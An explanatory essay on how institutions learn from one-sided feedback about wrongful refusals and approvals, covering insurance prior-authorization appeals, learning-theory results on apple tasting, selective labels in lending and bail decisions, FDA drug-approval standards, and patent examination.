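The size of the bias depends on k, the appeal rate for wrongful denials divided by the appeal rate for rightful ones. If we assume for now that every successful appeal corrects a wrongful denial and every failed appeal confirms a rightful one, the ratio of wrongful to rightful denials among those appealed is 80.7 to 19.3, or about 4.2. Among all denials, it is about 4.2/k.

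| k | Share of all denials that are wrong | Wrongful denials in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 3.3 million |
| 5 | 46% | 1.9 million |
| 10 | 29% | 1.2 million |
| 20 | 17% | 0.7 million |
| 41 | 9% | 0.4 million |

The same appeal figures fit every row, including the last, where people appeal every wrongful denial. The true share of wrongful denials could even exceed 81% if people who were wrongly denied were less likely to appeal than others, perhaps because they were sicker.

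A successful appeal does not always mean that the reviewer made a mistake. The first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later, a possibility that KFF's researchers raised about earlier figures, according to Axios' *Medicare Advantage plans denied 2M prior authorization requests* (2023). The patient had to wait in either case, but an insurer would fix missing paperwork differently from bad judgment.

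Random sampling avoids the bias. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on a random sample of 250 prior-authorization denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, insurers would have wrongly denied about 530,000 requests in 2024, and appeals would have had to correct about 70% of them to account for the 380,000 reversals. That is hard to believe because people appeal so few denials. Either insurers have become less accurate since 2019 or many appeals succeeded because of new documents.

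All these figures leave out permissive errors. Insurers approved about 49 million requests in 2024. If 2% of those were for useless or fraudulent care, insurers made nearly a million permissive errors, and none would appear in the appeal statistics. Checking a sample of 400 approvals would give the error rate to within about five percentage points at worst, but measuring a rate as low as 2% with any precision would take a few thousand.

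### Does a signature mean that anyone reviewed the case?

In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna used to check claims after treatment. Software compared the procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted as reasons for it. The software paid the claims that matched and sent the rest to a Cigna doctor, who could deny them in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

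Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, that it matched codes with simple software rather than AI, and that it never prevented care because the patients had already been treated. But a denial after treatment can still leave someone with a bill. The doctor's signature also adds nothing if a code mismatch is enough to justify a denial, and 1.2 seconds is too short to find out why the codes don't match if it isn't, so the error rates are those of the software in both cases.

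Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. An important issue was whether Cigna could rely on PxDx when its plans required a medical director to decide medical necessity. The ruling did not decide whether the denials were wrong. Other insurers face similar complaints. In *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) call for more transparency about how AI tools approve claims as well as how they deny them.

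SB 1120 makes a PxDx-style signature harder to defend. Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised* explains that the clinician must have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records. This requirement is hard to enforce because a signed denial looks the same whether the clinician spent a second or an hour on it. Clinicians who see hundreds of correct recommendations may also start agreeing out of habit, as people do with software prompts. In WISeR, the clinicians work for companies that earn money when they agree to a denial.

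One way to test whether clinicians review denials is to mix in requests that an independent panel has already judged valid, have the software recommend denying them, and count how many of those denials the clinicians sign. The insurer would have to correct these planted denials before they reached a patient. Regulators could instead require insurers to record how long each file was open, but that would be less informative because a clinician can leave a file open without reading it. The same method of planting requests works for approvals, using ones that the panel has judged useless or fraudulent.

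## Loans and bail: refused cases leave no outcome to check

An insurer can estimate how many of its denials are wrong by having independent doctors review a sample of them. A bank cannot do the same with rejected loan applications, because no expert can tell from a file whether the applicant would have repaid. The bank finds out only by lending the money, so it sees its wrong approvals but not its wrong refusals. Courts deciding on bail have the same problem. They can observe whether a released defendant misses the trial or commits another crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

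This is one-sided feedback, and appeals do not remove it. An applicant who receives a credit notice can correct mistakes in the file, but that only improves the bank's forecast of whether the applicant would repay.

### How a wrong belief survives

Suppose a bank earns $100 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $900 on each default, so it should lend to anyone whose risk of default is below 10%. It has lent to 20 taxi drivers, three of whom defaulted. It concludes that taxi drivers have a 15% risk and stops lending to them. In fact their risk is 6%, and the bank was unlucky. At that risk, about one in nine groups of 20 borrowers would have three or more defaults.

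Each year 1,000 taxi drivers apply and the bank refuses them all, although 940 would have repaid. The loans would have earned an average of $40 each, so the bank forgoes $40,000 a year. Its estimate never changes, because the only taxi drivers in its records are the original 20. Retraining its software on newer loans doesn't help, since none of those went to taxi drivers. The bank's low default rate makes the policy look successful.

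The bank would soon correct the opposite mistake. If it believed the risk was 6% when it was really 15%, it would lend and lose an average of $50 per loan. After 200 loans, it would see about 30 defaults instead of the 12 it expected. A bank that starts by rating as many groups too harshly as too generously will therefore end up with mostly errors that are too harsh, even if it has no prejudice against anyone.

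### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long modelled this problem mathematically in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992) and analysed the model at length in *Apple Tasting* (2000). A learner is given a series of T apples, some of them rotten. For each one it predicts 1 (good) and tastes the apple, or predicts 0 (rotten) and throws it away. It sees the true label only when it predicts 1. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one each count as one mistake. An adversary picks the apples, so any guarantee holds for every possible sequence.

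The remedy is to taste some of the apples that the learner's rule would discard. Suppose that a learner with full feedback would make at most M₊ permissive errors and M₋ restrictive errors before it learned the right rule. With one-sided feedback, it still notices the permissive errors. To find the restrictive ones, it tastes each apple it would otherwise discard with probability q. On average, it tastes at most qT rotten apples in these trials. Each restrictive error repeats about 1/q times before a trial exposes it, so there are about M₋/q restrictive errors in total. The sum qT + M₋/q is smallest when q = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(TM₋).

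This matches the guarantee that Helmbold and colleagues proved. A later paper, *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023), gives it as at most M₊ + 2√(TM₋) mistakes on average. With M₊ = 10, M₋ = 4 and T = 10,000 apples, a learner with full feedback makes at most 14 mistakes. A learner with one-sided feedback tastes 2% of the apples it would otherwise discard and makes at most 410 mistakes on average. With a million apples, that limit rises to 4,010 but falls from 4.1% to 0.4% of the total. Helmbold and colleagues also showed that in some problems the number of mistakes must grow with the square root of T, whatever the learner does.

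In practice the learner doesn't know M₋ in advance. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) uses a version that adjusts as it goes. The learner tastes an apple that it expects to be bad with probability √((m + 1)/t), where m is the number of mistakes and t the number of apples tasted so far. After 400 apples and 3 mistakes, the probability is 10%. If the learner reaches 10,000 apples without another mistake, the probability falls to 2%, though it never reaches zero.

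### What a learner can learn from one-sided feedback

Whether exploration succeeds depends on which rules the learner considers possible. Raman and colleagues first assume that one of these rules is always right. They prove that the number of mistakes then either stops growing, grows with the square root of the number of cases, or grows in proportion to the number of cases, which means that the learner never learns. With full feedback, square-root growth doesn't occur.

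Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of apple and exactly one is good. With full feedback the learner makes one mistake, because it finds out as soon as it discards a good apple. With one-sided feedback it may discard that kind again and again, and over T apples the number of mistakes grows with √T. If instead exactly one kind is bad, the learner can taste every apple until it meets the bad kind, so it makes only one mistake even with one-sided feedback. Raman and colleagues measure the difference between these cases with a number called the effective width, W. Roughly, W − 1 is the number of good apples that an adversary can hide in an endless run of bad ones, and the number of mistakes grows with √((W − 1)T).

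If the list of rules is finite, W is 1 and the theorem guarantees that some way of learning eventually stops making mistakes. It doesn't guarantee that every way does. The bank in the example had only a few beliefs to choose between, but it stayed wrong forever because it never made a trial loan.

Borrowers are less predictable than these apples. Two people with identical files may behave differently, so no rule is always right, and Raman and colleagues count how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best rule on the list. Over T cases, the best achievable excess lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T). L, the Littlestone dimension, is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best non-random learner when one rule is always right and the learner sees every outcome. For L = 5 and a million cases, the excess is between about 800 and 25,000 mistakes, or at most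 2.5% of cases. A lender that explores can therefore do nearly as well as the best rule on its list despite noisy outcomes, but it may need a great many loans to do so.

These methods rely on randomness, which could be awkward for a bank that has to explain why it approved one applicant and refused another just like them. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that randomness isn't essential. When one rule is always right, a learner without randomness can learn exactly the same lists of rules, with a slightly worse guarantee of order √(LT log T). The disadvantage is larger when outcomes are noisy. A bank could therefore choose its trial loans by a fixed, published procedure, though it would need more of them.

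It also helps if the learner can decide which case to try next. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, give the example of a company choosing which applicants to interview. They find four possibilities instead of three, because for some lists the number of mistakes keeps growing, but no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. The benefit can be large. Suppose that everyone above some unknown credit score repays and everyone below it defaults. An adversary who picks the order can force endless mistakes by presenting scores the learner is unsure about. If the lender picks the order instead, it can start with the highest score, work down and stop at the first default, after one mistake. This works only if the score ranks people correctly. If it wrongly puts all taxi drivers near the bottom, the lender stops before reaching them.

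The theory is a limited guide to lending because it counts both kinds of error equally and assumes that the learner sees the result at once. A borrower may default years after taking out the loan.

### What lenient judges reveal about bail

Courts can learn something about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, without running experiments, because some judges are more lenient than others. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. A lenient judge then releases some defendants like those a stricter judge would have jailed.

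Suppose two judges handle 1,000 cases each. The strict one releases 700 defendants, of whom 105 fail to return to court. The lenient one releases 900, of whom 149 fail to return. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would release and 200 more, those 200 people account for the extra 44 failures, and the other 156 returned. The strict judge therefore jails at least 156 people per 1,000 cases who would have returned. This number can't be calculated from the strict judge's own records.

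*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses this variation to compare algorithms with human decision-makers. Its title refers to data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. The paper's method, contraction, starts with the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known. The algorithm ranks them by risk and hypothetically jails the riskiest 200, leaving 700 free, as many as the strict judge released. If 64 of those 200 had failed to return, 85 failures remain, compared with the strict judge's 105. The algorithm has then done better at the same release rate, and the comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. The paper tests the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

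In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions using data on about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In one simulation, replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm's reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Violent crime also fell, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

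The jailing result is the less certain of the two. Contraction can test an algorithm that jails more people than a lenient judge, but cutting jailing by 41.9% means releasing many people whom judges jailed. Their outcomes are missing, so the researchers estimated them from released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed people for good reasons that don't appear in the records, such as something they noticed in the courtroom, the estimate is too optimistic. The 24.7% figure has some of the same weakness, because the algorithm also releases some defendants whom judges jailed and jails others instead.

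Lenient judges reduce this uncertainty but cannot remove it. In the example, even the lenient judge jails 100 people out of 1,000. If the court had released everyone, the share failing to return would have been between 14.9%, if all 100 had come back, and 24.9%, if none had. The comparison also gives little guidance on what judges should want. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequity, so jailing someone with a low predicted risk is not always a mistake by the judge's own standards. The simulation also assumes that the algorithm decides, but real judges don't always follow such advice.

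Contraction also works only when decision-makers disagree. When most lenders rely on the same company's score, as in the SCHUFA case, they tend to refuse the same people, and no lenient lender's records show whether those people would have repaid. Automation can therefore remove evidence that human inconsistency used to provide.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests another way to fill the gap, by learning from the experts' decisions in cases where they are very confident. This is sensible if their confidence comes from experience of similar cases. But if every loan officer shares the mistaken belief about taxi drivers, the software will learn it too. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes missing outcomes as a central difficulty in testing AI systems for high-stakes decisions and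 welcomes new statistical methods that a team led by Ben-Michael demonstrated in a criminal-justice setting.

### When lopsided errors need a justification

One-sided feedback also makes it easier for decision-makers to favour themselves. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat companies and public bodies that make important decisions as agents of the public, with interests that may differ from the public's. They propose examining a decision-maker's error profile, meaning how often it makes each kind of error and for which groups. (They call a permissive error a "false positive" because they define a positive decision as one that benefits the person.) If one kind of error is much more common, they argue, the decision-maker should have to justify the imbalance and disclose enough about the system for others to judge the explanation.

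Some imbalances benefit society, as in criminal trials. Cofone and Strandburg add that denying food stamps to a family that needs them almost certainly does more harm than giving them to one that doesn't, so a benefits office should lean towards approval. One kind of error may also be more expensive to prevent than the other.

The same patterns can arise from self-interest. A cautious lender may turn away many people who would have repaid because its managers mostly notice defaults. An agency may refuse people to avoid having to serve them, or approve too many to avoid complaints. Lenders can also be too generous when they profit from risky loans, as some did before the subprime mortgage crisis. Outsiders see the imbalance but not the motive, so Cofone and Strandburg treat an imbalance as grounds for an inquiry and not as proof. They worry less about it when both error rates are low.

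They also compare the mix of errors across groups. COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants. But its errors more often hurt Black defendants, by wrongly predicting that they would reoffend, and more often helped white defendants, by wrongly predicting that they wouldn't.

Companies often resist disclosure by saying it would reveal trade secrets or help applicants cheat the system. Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosing error rates does neither, so regulators can require the rates routinely and ask for more information only if they look suspicious. This is a good proposal, but an imbalance in error rates is only weak evidence of a problem, because a lender with a cost ratio of 9 should refuse more good borrowers than one with a ratio of 1. A regulator therefore also needs to know what ratio the lender uses and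 whether it is reasonable.

Under the threshold rule, a lender that refuses everyone with a risk above p acts as if a default were (1 − p)/p times as bad as a lost customer. Suppose the bank that earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $900 on a default refuses everyone above 2%. It is acting as if a default were 49 times as bad, although its loss is only 9 times its profit. Even the 10% threshold that maximises the bank's profit may be too strict for society. Cofone and Strandburg mention student loans, because education benefits people other than the borrower. If each repaid loan brings others $200 in benefits, a wrongful refusal costs society $300 and the right threshold is 25%. A bank that stops at 10% then refuses students with risks between 10% and 25%, whom the public would want it to fund.

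Measuring the error profile is harder. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, checking how past decisions turned out, or using the developers' training and test data. In lending, past outcomes and developers' data usually cover only approved applicants. A profile based on them shows no restrictive errors, so the most cautious lender could look the best. To find these errors, a regulator has to look for lenders that approved similar people or ask for trial approvals.

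### Trial approvals that can harm people

Screening programmes can recheck samples of normal results because the scans still exist, but lenders and courts can check a refusal only by granting the loan or release. To explore, Brantley and colleagues' software has a human expert label another word, which at worst wastes some time. But a trial loan can leave someone in debt, and a trial release can lead to a crime against somebody who never agreed to take part.

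Refusing to explore also harms people. The bank turns away 940 creditworthy taxi drivers a year, and the strict judge jails 156 people who would have returned to court. Suppose the bank makes trial loans to 200 taxi drivers. If its belief is right, about 30 will default and it will lose around $10,000. If its belief is wrong, about 12 will default, it will earn $8,000, and it can then earn $40,000 a year by lending to the whole group. Over five years, the trial is worthwhile for the bank if there is at least a 5% chance that its belief is wrong.

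That calculation leaves out the borrowers. Cofone and Strandburg point out that borrowers who can't repay may be worse off for having received a loan, and that their defaults can also hurt others in the same group by reinforcing stereotypes and adding bad data to credit scores. A badly designed trial could therefore strengthen the belief it was meant to test. The bank can limit the damage by making small loans, explaining the trial to applicants and keeping defaults on trial loans out of credit records. It is also fair for the bank to bear most of the losses, since it gains from the information.

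Choosing cases near the threshold reduces the cost further. Approving someone whose risk p is above the threshold costs, on average, (P + R) times the distance between p and the threshold. For the bank, a trial loan to someone with a 12% risk costs $20, while one to someone with a 40% risk costs $300. The bank can use the cheap trials near the threshold to check whether the threshold is in the right place, but not to correct a mistaken belief that a whole group's risk is far above it. To correct such a belief, the bank has to approve a few people it considers bad risks, and the case for doing so is strongest when its evidence about them is old or comes from a small sample.

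Consent can justify much of the risk in lending, because the borrower is one of the main people at risk and can turn the loan down. It justifies much less in bail, because almost any defendant would agree to an experimental release but a future victim has no say. A court should therefore learn what it can from differences between judges before it adds any experimental releases. If it then adds them, it should begin with defendants for whom the main risk is a missed hearing, and stop if failures exceed a limit it set in advance. It should not complete a data set by releasing someone who has threatened to kill a witness, even though the error rate for such cases will then remain unknown.

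## Drug approval: weighing a harmful drug against a delayed one

A drug regulator, like a lender or a court, learns more about its wrong approvals than about its wrong refusals. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a harmful drug, doctors eventually report the injuries. But if it refuses or delays a good one, patients die of a disease they already had, and nothing in their records links their deaths to the lack of the drug.

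### Why the two errors attract unequal blame

A heart drug might prevent 1,000 deaths a year and cause 20. If the FDA approves it, journalists can find the families of the 20 people it kills. Nobody can identify the 1,000 people it saves, because they look like patients who would have survived anyway. If the FDA refuses it, the 1,000 deaths look like ordinary heart disease. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market think tank, describes such victims as being in an "invisible graveyard" and argues that the FDA therefore has an incentive to delay new drugs.

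Politicians have strengthened that incentive. Schmidt, an FDA commissioner in the 1970s, said Congress had held so many hearings to criticise approvals that the agency had "not even attempted to count them" (quoted in Seidman 1977, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*). He could not find one hearing in the FDA's history about a failure to approve a drug.

Drug companies also put pressure on the FDA. A company always knows when the FDA has refused its drug, and it has the money to argue. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told Senator Edward Kennedy that pressure from industry was 1,000 times greater than pressure from consumer groups. This pressure favors approval, so unequal blame doesn't prove that the FDA refuses too many drugs. But companies push hardest for profitable drugs, so the pressure is weak when a drug treats a rare disease, and absent when nobody developed the drug because testing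 would have cost too much.

### Peltzman's case against the 1962 drug law

Before 1962, a manufacturer had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it unless the agency objected within sixty days. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries, led Congress to change the law. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept thalidomide off the American market because its testing was inadequate. But doctors had already received more than 2.5 million tablets as an "experimental" drug, and ten babies in the US had deformities as a result. The 1962 amendments gave the FDA control over human testing and required controlled studies showing that a drug works.

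In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the amendments did more harm than good. As Seidman explains his reasoning, if doctors before 1962 had been fooled into prescribing useless drugs, demand for those drugs should have fallen as the doctors learned the truth. Peltzman compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so there had been little waste for the law to prevent. He put the savings at about $100 million a year.

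On the other side, the number of new drugs fell by half, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine. Peltzman estimated that consumers lost $300–400 million a year from fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. On his estimates, the net loss was $250–350 million a year. He was less certain about safety, but thought patients would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major advances sooner.

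The FDA replied at Senate hearings that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years. Peltzman had already allowed for the earlier decline, and later objected that the FDA's criteria for importance were subjective.

A more serious objection is that sales don't measure medical value. Peltzman's method assumes that doctors notice when a drug doesn't work, but Seidman observes that they learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. Many patients recover anyway, so a useless drug can keep a good reputation for years. The law may therefore have prevented much more waste than Peltzman thought. His estimates of the losses are also uncertain, because he derived them from demand too.

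Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug available in Britain but not in the US, and called the study "totally useless" without one. Drugs that companies never developed have no names, so this test leaves them out. An FDA official testified to knowing of no such foreign drug that was "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this statement is close to a tautology, since the FDA considers a drug safe and effective only when the evidence meets its own standard for approval. By that definition, the FDA can never wrongly refuse a drug.

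The pharmacologist William Wardell provided better evidence by comparing the drugs that reached the market in Britain and the US between 1962 and 1971. Britain was more lenient, so its approvals show what the stricter US was missing. Wardell found the US considerably behind and concluded that it had lost more than it gained from its caution. The gap was extreme for cardiovascular drugs, as the FDA approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. FDA staff told Seidman that one official who could block them distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. The FDA then removed some of the bottlenecks, and in 1974 a senior official retracted its earlier denials.

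Such comparisons can also mislead if researchers make them too early. Practolol, one of the British drugs Peltzman mentioned at the hearings, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

### A different standard for each disease

Peltzman judged the law as a whole, but a regulator also has to decide how much evidence to demand for each drug. In a typical trial, half the patients take the new drug and half take a placebo or the existing treatment. By convention, the drug passes if its patients do so much better that a useless drug would match the result by luck only 2.5% of the time. This miss rate for useless drugs is the same for every disease.

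Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculate what the rate should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the US. They first give each disease a severity score between 0 and 1:

severity = (D + Y) / (D + N)

D is the number of people the disease kills in a year, and N is the number living with it. Y is the total health lost by those living with it, calculated using weights from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (a loss as bad as death). For example, mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005 and terminal cancer without medication has 0.519. If a disease kills 100 people and 900 others live with it, each losing a fifth of full health, its severity is (100 + 180)/1,000 = 0.28.

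The severity is the harm per patient of refusing an effective drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate the harm of approving a useless one by applying the same formula to the side effects of medical treatment in general, and get 0.07. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, so refusing an effective drug for it is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. Under the threshold rule, the FDA should approve any pancreatic cancer drug with less than a 91% chance of being useless. Prostate cancer has a severity of only 0.05, which makes the threshold 42%.

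They then look for the trial that does the least harm overall, assuming that half of the drugs tested work and that a working drug improves the average result by an eighth of a standard deviation. Larger trials make fewer errors, but they expose more participants to useless drugs and delay good ones. Each extra patient per group adds a delay that does 0.004% as much harm as refusing a good drug altogether.

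For a trial with n patients in each group, the drug should pass if its score (the difference between the groups, measured in standard errors) exceeds

d/2 − ln(k)/d

Here d = √(n/2)/8 is the average score of a working drug, and k is the harm of refusing a good drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has n = 1,027 patients per group, which makes d 2.83. The cutoff is only 0.59, compared with the conventional 1.96, and a useless drug scores above it 27.9% of the time.

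| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| *Conventional trial* | – | 1,345 | 2.5% | 10.0% |

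The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer, of which 50 work. With conventional trials, regulators would approve about one useless drug and refuse five good ones. With the trials that Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend, regulators would approve about 14 useless drugs and refuse fewer than one good one. Approving around 13 more useless drugs to avoid refusing about 4 good ones does less harm overall if refusing a good drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one.

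### How much depends on the assumptions

The claim that 2.5% is too lenient for prostate cancer depends on the size of the trial. The 1.2% figure is for a trial with 2,414 patients per group. With the conventional 1,345 per group, the same formula gives about 4% for prostate cancer and 18% for pancreatic cancer, so the usual 2.5% standard is too strict for both.

The result for pancreatic cancer depends on two other assumptions. One is that the harm of refusing an effective drug equals the entire burden of the disease, as if the drug would have cured patients. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a working drug improves results by only an eighth of a standard deviation. If an effective drug removes a tenth of the burden, the best rate for the conventional trial falls from 18% to about 5%.

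The other assumption is that half of all tested drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that increasing this share to 60% would raise the best rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%. If only one drug in ten works, the rate for the conventional trial is about 6%. Combining that with the smaller benefit gives about 1%, which is stricter than the current standard. The model also assumes that every useless drug has harmful side effects, which errs in the other direction because many have none.

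The model also treats the quality of the drugs companies test as fixed. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and an approved drug earns $500 million. If 2.5% of useless drugs are approved, testing one brings in $12.5 million on average, so the company loses money. If 27.9% are approved, testing one brings in about $140 million, and a company could profit from testing drugs it knows don't work. A more lenient standard would therefore lead companies to test worse drugs, which would justify a stricter standard.

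These problems affect the exact percentages more than the ranking. With other assumptions equal, a deadlier disease always justifies a more lenient standard, so a single rate for every disease is hard to defend.

### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA can also reduce delay by reviewing applications faster. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA has worked to deadlines in return. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved shortly before these deadlines with other drugs. After the FDA pointed out mistakes in the data, Carpenter issued corrected figures for approvals between 1993 and 2005. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reports that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared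 with 5% of the 226 others. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter accepted the corrections but said that the FDA's records also contained errors.

The percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs could noticeably change the result. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2 to 18 percentage points.

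It is plausible but disputed that the deadlines caused the problems. Reviewers may take longer over drugs with worrying data, and these drugs would then reach the deadline more often even if nobody hurried. In a larger analysis, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals pile up just before deadlines, which suggests that deadlines affect when the FDA decides. They also found that these approvals again had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli object in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis leaves out obvious confounding factors and contains several clear data errors.

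Even if hurried reviews do cause more safety problems, that doesn't contradict the argument for more lenient standards. A more lenient standard leads to fewer restrictive errors and more permissive ones, whereas a hurried reviewer may make more of both. The studies measure only permissive errors, because only approved drugs can have safety problems on the market. They also don't count the benefit to patients of getting the other 85% of near-deadline drugs sooner.

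The FDA tried even faster reviews under its Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the agency had quietly shelved the programme by November 2026.

### Publishing the refusal letters

When the FDA cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why and often suggesting fixes. For decades it treated most of these letters as confidential. In July 2025 it began publishing them, partly to correct what FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) describes as a possible "historical imbalance" in what the public sees.

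While the letters were secret, the public usually had to rely on the company's account of a refusal. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by the president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, describes a 2015 study in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The letters gave 687 reasons for refusal, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14%. A patient who read only the press releases could easily conclude that the FDA was being unreasonable.

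Publication has been erratic. The FDA paused it in April 2026 after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed manufacturer, confirmed the pause in July and resumed publication days later. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* that the agency plans a formal rule to allow early release. An industry lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert* argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violates the FDA's existing regulations. Another, practical obstacle is that staff must first remove trade secrets from each letter. Liu reported another apparent pause on 12 November.

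Within three weeks, however, the FDA had posted two new letters, which Hobbs (2026) discusses in *Watchdog Wednesday*. In one, the agency refused Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy a second time. In the other, it refused Summit's lung-cancer drug, ivonescimab, which had failed to show a statistically significant improvement in survival. Summit stressed in its announcement that no approved treatment for the same patients had shown one either. Because the letter is public, outsiders can compare Summit's explanation with the FDA's.

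The Summit case also shows why the choice of standard matters. On Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures, a lung-cancer drug should be approved at a false-positive rate of up to 14.6%, so a survival result could miss the conventional standard and still justify approval. But their figure uses disease data from 2010 and depends on the assumptions above, so it can't settle whether this refusal was a mistake. The letter can't settle that either, because it gives outsiders the FDA's reasons to challenge but can't show how patients would have fared on the drug.

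The FDA is changing its statistical standards only cautiously. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence to estimate the probability that a drug works. *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the FDA's decision to treat the earlier evidence as information rather than subjective belief. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) calls it disappointing that the first design method in the draft still sets the cutoff by how often a useless drug would pass. If the FDA fixes that rate at 2.5% for every disease, a drug for pancreatic cancer must meet the same limit as a drug for a mild condition.

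## Patents: separate checks on refusals and on grants

An invalid patent raises prices and keeps competitors out of a market, but this harm is less visible than the injuries from a harmful drug, which doctors can eventually count. The office that granted the patent may never learn of its mistake. For most of its history, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) let applicants appeal against refusals but gave outsiders no robust way to contest a grant. By contrast, a separate programme inside the office rechecked only decisions to grant.

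### How examination works

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited period. Each application lists claims, which define what the owner would control. An examiner searches for earlier patents, articles and products, known as prior art, and decides whether each claim describes something new that would not have been obvious to a specialist. If the examiner rejects a claim, the applicant can narrow it, argue for it or appeal.

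Whether an application is granted depends partly on who examines it. *Patent Trial and Appeal Board's Consistency-Enhancing Function* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) reports that the average examiner granted about 67% of applications between 2001 and 2017, with a standard deviation between examiners of about 20 percentage points. Differences between technologies explain only some of this variation. The office assigns applications more or less at random within groups of 15 to 20 examiners who work on the same technology. If two examiners in a group granted 57% and 77% of similar applications, they would disagree about at least 20 in every 100, and one of them would be wrong each time.

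### What appeals against refusals do to examiners

The Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB), a tribunal within the patent office, reviews examiners' decisions in panels of at least three judges. Until late 2012, the board and its predecessor could correct examiners who refused too many patents but could do little about those who granted too many. Opponents of a patent usually had to go to court, where a final ruling on validity came an average of 8.6 years after the grant, according to one estimate from 1998. Some other agencies hear appeals from both sides. For example, applicants can appeal when the Environmental Protection Agency refuses a permit to discharge pollutants, and environmental groups can appeal when it grants one.

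Reviewing only refusals cannot lower the miss rate, but allowing appeals only against refusals may also change decisions that nobody appeals, because an examiner who dislikes being overruled could avoid it by granting every application.

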